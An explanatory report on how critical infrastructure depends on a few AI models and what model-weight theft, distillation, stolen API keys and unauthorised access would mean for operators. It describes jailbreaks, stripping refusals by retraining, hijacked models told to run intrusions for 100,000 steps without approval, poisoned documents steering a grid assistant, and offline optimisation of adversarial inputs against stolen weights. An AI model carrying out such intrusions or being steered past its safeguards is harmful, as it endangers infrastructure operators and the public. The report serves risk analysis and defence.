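# Critical infrastructure's reliance on AI and the consequences of model theft

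## Model weights, theft and how well they are guarded

Model theft means copying an artificial intelligence model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without the developer's permission. The weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Power companies, banks, hospitals, telecom operators and governments now run some of their services on a small number of models developed by a handful of companies. If someone stole the weights of one of these models, part of the loss would fall on organisations that have no say in how well the developer guards them.

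Many of those organisations belong to what governments call critical infrastructure. United States law (42 U.S.C. 5195c) applies the term to systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, its economy, or public health and safety. Because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, a small private water utility can qualify, and so can software. The US government lists sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health care, financial services, communications and information technology. Under the statute's wording, a model could arguably qualify in its own right if enough of these sectors depended on it.

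### What weights are and how a model reaches an operator

A developer trains a language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and slightly adjusting its numbers, called weights, after each batch to improve its predictions. The weights stay fixed once training ends. To run the model, a computer turns a request into numbers, combines them with the weights layer after layer, and turns the result back into words. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and engineers elsewhere already know most of it, but they don't have the file of weights.

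A file of model weights is large but portable. The biggest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, had about 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The leading models of 2026 are probably much larger, though their developers rarely publish the figures. A thief would get the model without paying to train it. Training the most powerful models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

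Most operators (the organisations that run infrastructure services) never hold the weights of the models they use. A hospital that subscribes to a provider's service sends its requests over the internet, while the weights stay in the data centres of the provider or of a cloud company that works with it. Operators often use a model through another supplier's software, such as a hospital's patient-record system, and their staff may not know which model it is. Some operators keep a copy of a model on their own machines, usually an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download.

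Who has to guard the weights depends on where they are kept. The hospital in the example relies on the security of its provider and of every cloud company that stores a copy for the provider. An operator with a local copy relies on its own IT department. Nobody needs to steal a published open-weight model, but a version that a bank has retrained on its customers' transactions is secret, and the bank may spend much less on protecting it than an AI developer spends on protecting its own models.

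Developers also try to restrict what people do with a model, using measures called safeguards. Some are in the weights themselves, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy would still refuse them, but this would not stop a determined thief for long, since researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models with a modest amount of further training. Other safeguards are separate from the weights, so a thief who copied the file would not face them. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, identity checks and the power to close an account.

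Restricting a model's dangerous abilities can depend heavily on safeguards outside its weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the company sells Fable 5 generally and offers Mythos 5 by invitation because of its skill at attacking computer systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, explains that the difference is Fable 5's broader blocking classifiers. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

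OpenAI relies on a similar set of safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) lists refusals for ordinary users, vetted access for security professionals, monitoring of requests and account bans. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past GPT-5.5's safeguards whatever is being asked for. OpenAI says it has since dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Monitoring and bans matter because the other safeguards can fail in this way, and both work only if the model runs on the provider's computers.

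### Four events that people call theft

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios have both used the word "stealing" for distillation, which copies no weights. News reports use similar language for stolen credentials and intrusions. These events differ greatly for an operator because each leaves the thief with something different.

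The best-known leak of model weights is still that of LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share a file with one another. Meta could ask websites to take down links, but it could not recall the copies. Anyone who downloaded the file could run the model offline indefinitely, without fees, logs or account bans, and could retrain it at will. They also had white-box access, meaning they could see the model's internal calculations, which makes it easier to find inputs that make it fail. The damage was modest, since LLaMA was a weak model by present standards and Meta itself published the weights of its successor a few months later. If Mythos 5 leaked, the copies would be just as impossible to recall, and the model would be much more dangerous.

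**Distillation** means sending a model a great many requests, collecting the answers and training another model on them. On 8 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens (fragments of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers of access, which made the campaigns harder to spot, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware. CyberScoop quotes them describing distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.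 These are accusations, and some of the evidence will have come from American companies that compete with the accused.

The copier gets its own model with part of the original's ability, but how large a part is hard to tell. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios said in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip away guardrails. Transformer is more cautious, noting that nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model, comes from distillation rather than from the company's own engineers.

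Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful when the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gains real ability in coding, cyber-offence or biology. It tested its defences, which include rewriting some of the model's intermediate text as shorter paraphrases, by training other models on its own transcripts. According to rud.is's summary, the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the defences highly robust against someone deliberately trying to bypass them.

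The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter answers when they suspect malicious distillation. A legitimate operator that sends many automated requests might also look suspicious, and if the provider misjudged it, the operator would receive slightly worse answers without knowing why. None of the agencies has described such a case, but a utility or bank would have reason to ask its provider about it.

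**Stolen accounts.** Software usually logs in to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who finds the key can send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. Some criminals also sell this access. Early in 2025 Microsoft described a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members had collected customers' exposed credentials, used them to get into AI services and resold the access.

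Researchers at the security company Symantec have since used a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service to catch attackers who wanted the access for themselves. The attackers sent the decoy their full set of instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, they wanted the model to scan for targets, break into them, take databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests while the researchers watched, most of them reconnaissance.

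A thief who uses a stolen account is still subject to the model's safeguards, which is why the attackers in Symantec's case wrapped their requests in a jailbreak. Using someone else's account keeps attackers anonymous and spares them bans on their own accounts. The account's owner may lose more than money. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account against the customer's own systems, data and employees, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

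**Unauthorised access to a hosted model.** Intruders sometimes reach a model that the provider has not opened to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). A handful of people in a private online forum were using it that same day. Bloomberg News broke the story two weeks later (Reuters version in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg reported that the group used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it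 was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one outside vendor's environment.

Anthropic probably described the same episode in its risk report of August 2026. The model and the month match, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which recounts the report's version, does not connect the two. In that version, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For roughly two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models in existence, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic could contain the access within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors did not have the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

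### How well developers guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, contains the usual scale for how well model weights are guarded. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, represents the strongest class of attacker that a developer could probably hold off. The classes differ in the people, time and money behind a single operation.

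| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
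| SL5 | The most capable states, in operations to which they give top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it. If so, each company can more or less keep out criminals, but neither can count on keeping out a capable foreign intelligence service. The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions, according to the Reuters text carried by Daily Sabah.

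Both companies did comment elsewhere, and neither disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reported. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security on which industry and government have to work together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and mentioned several layers of protection, including AI tools.

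*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a Hindustan Times article by Gupta, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security. Rosen went further than the anonymous sources, telling the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said in the same Hindustan Times article that the laboratories could do a lot more and that someone should require them to.

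The story had more force because two days earlier the NSA had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, which protects bank transfers, government communications and much else. US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Still, a model that can help break encryption is worth far more to an intelligence service than an ordinary writing assistant, and SL3 does not stop the agencies most likely to want it.

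Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 broadly agrees with the newspaper's account. The company wrote that its protections aim to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer can yet stop attackers of that kind. Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, belongs to a different scale from RAND's despite the similar name, so the two ratings can't be equated by name. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may explain the words "slightly below", since RAND's SL3 covers insider threats.

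There is less corroboration for OpenAI, only Rosen's remark and a statement about the whole industry from Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, after it accused DeepSeek of copying its models by distillation. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* reports, again citing the Financial Times, that the company moved important technology to offline computers, limited which employees could know about a project, put fingerprint scanners on office doors and blocked unapproved outside internet connections. These are sensible defences against spies and careless staff, but they don't prevent distillation, which works through the same service that paying customers use.

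Anthropic's report lists ten controls, which rud.is repeats. Two people must approve access to weights, privileged employees must reauthenticate every hour, computers run only approved programs, and the company limits how much data can leave its network in a given time. Because the weights are a large file, this last control means that a thief would need a long time to send them out and may be noticed. Research on compression suggests that a thief could shrink the weights first and finish in days instead of months. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats in the public version without indicating which six controls they apply to, so outsiders cannot tell how effective the controls are.

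Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. Its computing capacity is growing across several suppliers, whose security is uneven, and AI may improve attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. The company also argues that stealing weights will become relatively more attractive as providers check customers more strictly and make distillation less rewarding, because a model without safeguards will be harder to get by other means. If Anthropic is right about this, the defences that the three agencies asked for in September will push some attackers towards stealing weights, which providers cannot undo.

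### The public record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the LLaMA leak only if one excludes leaks through people who were allowed to have the file. At least one other model leaked this way. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks were thefts by the definition at the start of this section, although nobody broke into a developer's systems. The Mistral leak began with a customer's copy, so it is relevant to any operator that hosts a model itself.

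The incidents that became public in 2026 do not overturn the finding. According to Anthropic, the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview took no weights. The September advisory concerned distillation rather than weight theft. The Financial Times described weak defences but reported no loss.

A theft of model weights could go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an intelligence service that had obtained a leading model's weights would have every reason to keep quiet. Developers can also miss serious failures in their own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers on the platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors worked, along with the record of what the classifiers would have caught. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later searched about 133 million saved exchanges and found no clearly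 concerning misuse. Anthropic also concluded that other failures of this sort, still unknown to it, were more likely than it had thought. No weights were at stake, but the company had already published one risk report, in February 2026, without knowing that the gap existed.

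## How infrastructure comes to depend on a few models

A power company can depend on one model in four ways at once but have a contract covering only one of them. Its engineers may use the model directly. Software it buys may contain the model. Programmers may have used the model to write other software the company runs, and the security team may rely on it to spot intruders. These cases differ in the effect of a failure and in how likely anyone at the company is to know which model is involved.

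### Four forms of dependence

Direct use is the easiest to trace because every request specifies a model. A bank's program, for example, might send each customer complaint to a provider's model and get back a summary. If the model stops answering, staff have to read the complaints themselves. A wrong summary is worse, because someone may act on it before anyone checks it. Using the same model name also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour every day. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on real patient cases, reports that the same case sometimes got different answers on different dates.

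The bank's records also leave out any AI its staff use without permission. *SoK*, a literature review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, calls this shadow AI (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). It includes engineers' use of public chatbots for troubleshooting, code or help with an incident.

Operators also buy models inside other companies' products. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that more than half of business spending on AI in 2025 went to applications. If the model in a hospital's record system fails, the system may stop drafting discharge letters, or stop working altogether if the supplier has built everything around the model. The hospital then has to call the supplier, who has to call the model's provider. The supplier may also change models without telling its customers. An AI bill of materials, which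 lists the parts of an AI product, would help, but Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for making one immature.

A built-in model can also do harm while it appears to work. In a hypothetical CSIRO scenario, a grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant during incidents. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it.

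Software written by AI keeps running if the model disappears. The operator is left with any flaws already in the code, and repairs may be slower if the programmers no longer work well without the model. Microsoft's chief executive has said that AI writes about 30% of the company's code, and GitHub puts the average for its Copilot assistant at 46%. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the US advocacy group ARI, repeats both figures but notes that the companies have a commercial reason to estimate high.

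Flaws in AI-written code tend to recur across models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. An operator would rarely know which model wrote a program, because finished code isn't labelled.

Attackers also target the coding tools themselves. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension with 964,000 installations. According to ARI, the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

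In cyber defence, models sort alerts, classify malicious software and look for weak settings. Human analysts notice when a model stops, because alerts pile up, but they see nothing unusual if it keeps running and misses an intrusion. Operators usually buy these tools from security companies, so they may not know which model a tool uses.

The same model may even have written the code that it is supposed to protect. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that a flaw gets past both the AI that writes software and the AI that checks it:

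P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the writer leaves a flaw in a piece of work, t is the chance that the checker misses such a flaw, and E is the average over all the work. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same work is difficult for both. Suppose that neither model errs on the easier half of the work, but on the harder half the writer leaves a flaw 20% of the time and the checker misses 40% of flaws. The average rates are then 10% and 20%, so independent failures would leave an undetected flaw in 2% of the work, but the actual figure is 4%. Ghanem expects the covariance to be larger for models with a shared origin, but calls it a hypothesis that writing, defending and testing all fail together, because nobody has measured this across all three.

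### How dependence deepens

An operator's replacement time is the time it needs to move from a failed or withdrawn model to another model or to manual work. Replacement time can increase long after the operator adopts the model, for three reasons.

Staff may lose practice at the manual task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) measured this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When experienced doctors worked without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the drop, and the AI recognised images rather than writing text. Still, it is direct evidence that skill can fade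 within months. Human oversight also gets worse once an automated system has given its answer, according to a 2012 review, cited by ARI, of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military.

The second reason is that engineers tune software to one version of a model. They adjust the prompts, the filters on answers and the tests until the system works, and another model may respond differently to the same prompts. Ghanem reports that renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's judgement of whether the code was vulnerable in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model, but anyone who replaces a model in a safety-related system would still have to test the new one from the beginning.

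A hospital that changes AI models has to retest its software and retrain its staff. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between the leading coding models minimal. He is the lead economist at Ramp, a business payments company, and sees firms change suppliers all the time. He is probably right about a programmer who opens a different coding tool, but the hospital's retesting and retraining costs don't appear in payment data.

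Finally, operators give models more authority to act. A model that began by drafting recommendations may later carry them out after a person approves, and then without approval. Good results can make this tempting. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. According to Ghanem, they also produced accepted repairs for 68% of the flaws they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

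Thapa and colleagues warn that automated systems can act so fast that they finish before anyone reviews the action. They don't measure how often operators let systems act without review. Ghanem would decide case by case whether to allow it, based on how serious, reversible and urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker might be involved. By these criteria, letting a model block a suspicious internet address on its own is safer than letting it disconnect a substation.

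### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the providers' squared market shares. It equals 1 if one provider has the whole market and approaches 0 if many small providers share it. One divided by the index gives the effective number of providers, meaning the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same concentration.

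Menlo Ventures surveyed businesses in mid-2025 about the models they used in production, and Menlo Ventures (2025) published these shares:

| Provider | Share of use | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 0.1024 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Google | 20% | 0.0400 |
| Meta | 9% | 0.0081 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.0001 |
| **Total of those listed** | **87%** | **0.2131** |

If many tiny providers split the remaining 13%, they add almost nothing to the index, and the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.2131, or about 4.7. If a single company had all of it, the index would be 0.23 and the effective number about 4.3. So the market was about as concentrated as one with four or five equal providers. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which use percentages instead of fractions, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points, and this one would score at least 2,131. It was still less concentrated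 than at the end of 2023, when OpenAI alone had half the market and the effective number was therefore at most four.

Another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. That share would mean an effective number of at most 3.2. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranks its own investment first. Menlo also measured use, whereas a16z measured spending.

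The most recent figures come from Ramp. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 34.4% of the businesses using Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. These percentages cannot be used to calculate a Herfindahl index, because one business can count towards both. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* put the overlap at 16% of businesses in early 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that Ramp's data show which companies businesses pay but not how much they use the models, and that Ramp's customers are mostly American. Cheaper Chinese models have not changed the ranking so far, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at either company.

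All of these surveys cover businesses in general. Utilities and hospitals may use a different mix of models, and one model may dominate a sector even if several compete in the wider market.

### Suppliers that share a provider

An operator that counts its suppliers can badly overestimate its diversity. If a hospital group buys equal amounts of AI software from ten suppliers, its effective number of suppliers is ten. But if six of the ten run their products on Anthropic's models and the other four on OpenAI's, the index at the provider level is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the effective number of providers is 1.9. If all ten use the same provider, the effective number falls to one. The hospital group cannot do this calculation unless its suppliers tell it which models they use.

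Two companies can also meet formal rules for independence and still license the same model. Ghanem gives the example of IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that defines independent checking of software by its technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer.

The CSIRO review treats this as common-mode exposure, where one upstream compromise may affect many deployments at once. Thapa and colleagues apply the idea to shared models and to supporting components such as software libraries, document collections and update channels. They divide the risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure into five parts: new abilities for attackers and defenders, hidden ways into a system, the spread of failures between systems, the loss of human control, and organisations' capacity to respond. A stolen model matters most for the first three.

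The review synthesises literature and measures no incidents. It kept 226 of the 250 records screened and sorted them by the risks they discussed. It assigned 157 to new abilities but only 23 to the spread of failures, and describes the evidence on spread as sparse. It cautions that the counts show how much people have written about a risk, not how often it has caused trouble. There are therefore good reasons to think that systems sharing a model could fail in the same way at once, but there is little direct observation of this in infrastructure.

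### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from two providers protects an operator against losing either one, if the second model is ready to use. To guard against wrong answers, the operator also needs the two models to make different mistakes, but researchers have found that models from different providers often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with about 13%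 for random choice. Rates were higher for models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for those similarities.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between the models. An operator that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection against wrong answers.

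Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models agree on them more often than random choice would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they estimated the expected agreement from the mistakes of the other 36 models on the same questions. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. On the shared-failure scale, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, about half as much but still more than expected. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not help identify the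 more independent pairs.

Models from different providers may still make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Keeping an open-weight model in reserve might therefore help an operator avoid shared errors, but the leading models were more accurate on this test, and the most independent group of judges did not always produce the most accurate vote.

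Tests in medicine and law found similar overlaps. *ClinEdge* tested seven systems on 32 patient cases, 11 of which all seven failed. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority picked the same wrong option. In one, six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed conservative care. The sample is small, and the systems agreed on passes and failures only moderately more often than expected by chance (74.4% against 66.8%). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

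Operators that share one model should expect their mistakes to overlap even more. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, using two versions of the documents for each question. When Gemini got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. For GPT-5.5, the ratio was 6.8. Most of the mistakes were therefore consistent rather than random, so two banks using the same model could misjudge similar applicants in similar ways.

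Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would lead people to make mistakes too.

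Ron and colleagues also found that majority voting among three programs reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, but a group of three failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit using twelve mostly older or smaller models and 224 programming problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if failures were independent, but only 27% when all three programs came from the same model.

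Voting looks better in the two coding studies than in the Colombian legal study partly because the coding studies compared a vote with the average program, while the legal study compared it with the best model. An operator that already uses the best available model has less to gain from asking two others.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop risk losing all of it to one disease. Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied this idea to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that if nearly every computer runs the same operating system, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it almost everywhere, and each infected machine can help infect others. They added that Microsoft's efforts to keep customers from leaving made the danger worse. The paper is a close precedent for model theft because it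 was concerned with deliberate attacks, but a language model doesn't spread between machines as a worm does, so an attacker would have to reach each operator separately.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that this view was too simple. Uniform systems are easier to configure correctly, and software can introduce variety automatically, for instance by arranging each computer's memory differently so that one attack doesn't work on all of them. The benefit of uniformity carries over well to AI, because a provider that corrects a fault in a hosted model corrects it for every customer. Automatic variety carries over less well, since every copy of a model has the same weights.

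Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that relying on a shared algorithm can do harm even without an attacker. In their model, companies hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use either its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any one company's judgement. Each company may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet the companies together can end up with worse employees. A company that chooses after its rivals learns nothing new from a ranking they have already used, while its own judgement might have caught a good applicant the ranking missed.

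Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate part of this problem. Each of 20 simulated firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently and at random. Some mortgage applicants could likewise be refused by every bank if banks used similar models. Kim and colleagues also cite Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who argued in 2024 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more firms to choose from. Their argument fits power grids less well, since utilities don't compete for a common pool of applicants.

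Using more providers gives thieves more sets of weights to steal, which is the strongest objection to diversity for operators worried about theft. A hospital that uses two models is exposed if a thief takes either one. A small developer is also unlikely to guard its weights better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which reportedly cannot yet keep out the most capable states.

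## What a thief can learn about systems that run the stolen model

Someone who runs a stolen model can practise attacks on the systems that depend on it. Suppose a bank uses the model to flag fraudulent invoices. The thief can test forged invoices on the copy until one passes, then send only that one to the bank. The model's provider might have noticed hundreds of strange requests, but it never sees these tests because they run on the thief's copy.

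### What the weights add to an attack

Researchers classify attacks on models by how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only send inputs and look at outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data. A thief who has the weights but not the training data falls between the two by NIST's definitions, though most researchers would still call the attack white-box. The thief also wouldn't know the bank's instructions to the model or what other checks the bank makes on an invoice.

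Like the people who downloaded LLaMA, the thief can test the model without fees, request limits, logs or account bans. The thief still has to pay for the computers to run it, which are expensive for a leading model.

The weights also make the search itself more efficient. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

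minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, such as a malicious file, and δ is the attacker's change to it. f(x) is the model's output for the original and f(x + δ) its output for the altered version. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the number of altered bytes. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a different output. In practice the altered input must also still serve its purpose, so a malicious file has to run and a forged invoice has to look like an invoice. An attacker who wants one particular wrong output, t, replaces the condition with f(x + δ) = t.

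For a model that writes text, the attacker looks for words to insert into a document:

choose s to maximise P(y | p, s; θ)

P is the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y, such as "approve", when it receives the inserted words s and the rest of its input, p. A thief knows θ but usually has to guess p, because p includes the operator's instructions. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) therefore also searched for "universal" strings, which work with many values of p.

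*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much having the exact weights helps an attacker. The target was Magika, a small Google model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, which gives about 390,000 ways to change a single byte. An attacker with the weights can estimate the effect of all these changes in a single calculation, instead of having to try many of them one at a time.

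Google had published the Magika weights that Gmail was running, so an attacker did not need to steal them. Changing 13 bytes of a file misled the model in 90% of cases, and the files still worked. The researchers then repeated the attack on a copy with the same design that they had retrained from a different random starting point. When they changed 10 bytes and did not require the file to still work, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the original weights and 35% of the time on the retrained copy.

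Attackers could close much of this gap by training many stand-in models and searching for changes that misled all of them. Magika is small enough that the researchers trained 512 stand-ins in one test. Hardly anyone could afford to train even one stand-in for a leading language model, so its exact weights are probably worth more to attackers than Magika's.

Google has since changed the version in Gmail. The new version scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it, and even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues caution that this protects against people who have only the public version. Someone who stole the deployed model and its key could still succeed.

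### From the stolen copy to the operator

A wrong answer on the thief's own computer harms nobody by itself. Suppose a bank has retrained a leading model on its past transactions and uses it to hold suspicious payments. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two researchers who co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights, warns that a thief who stole such a model could learn how the bank detects fraud and how to avoid detection.

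The thief begins by finding a forged invoice that the stolen copy accepts. The bank's model may still reject it if the bank runs a different version, or if its software also gives the model information the thief doesn't have, such as the customer's payment history.

The invoice then has to reach the bank's model, which is easy because a bank's customers receive invoices by email every day. Reaching a utility's document assistant that reads only the company's manuals would be much harder, since the attacker would first have to get into the document store. An operator can make this step difficult by restricting whose documents the model reads.

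The invoice must also get past the other checks around the model. Many banks apply fixed rules, such as holding any first payment to a new account. The thief doesn't have these rules and can't test against them offline. The Gmail researchers faced the same difficulty when they tried their attack on the live service, with Google's permission. To reach Magika, they had to remove the file's extension, choose malware that popular antivirus scanners missed, and get past older file-type checks. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account of theirs, but a real victim would still have had to open an attachment with no extension.

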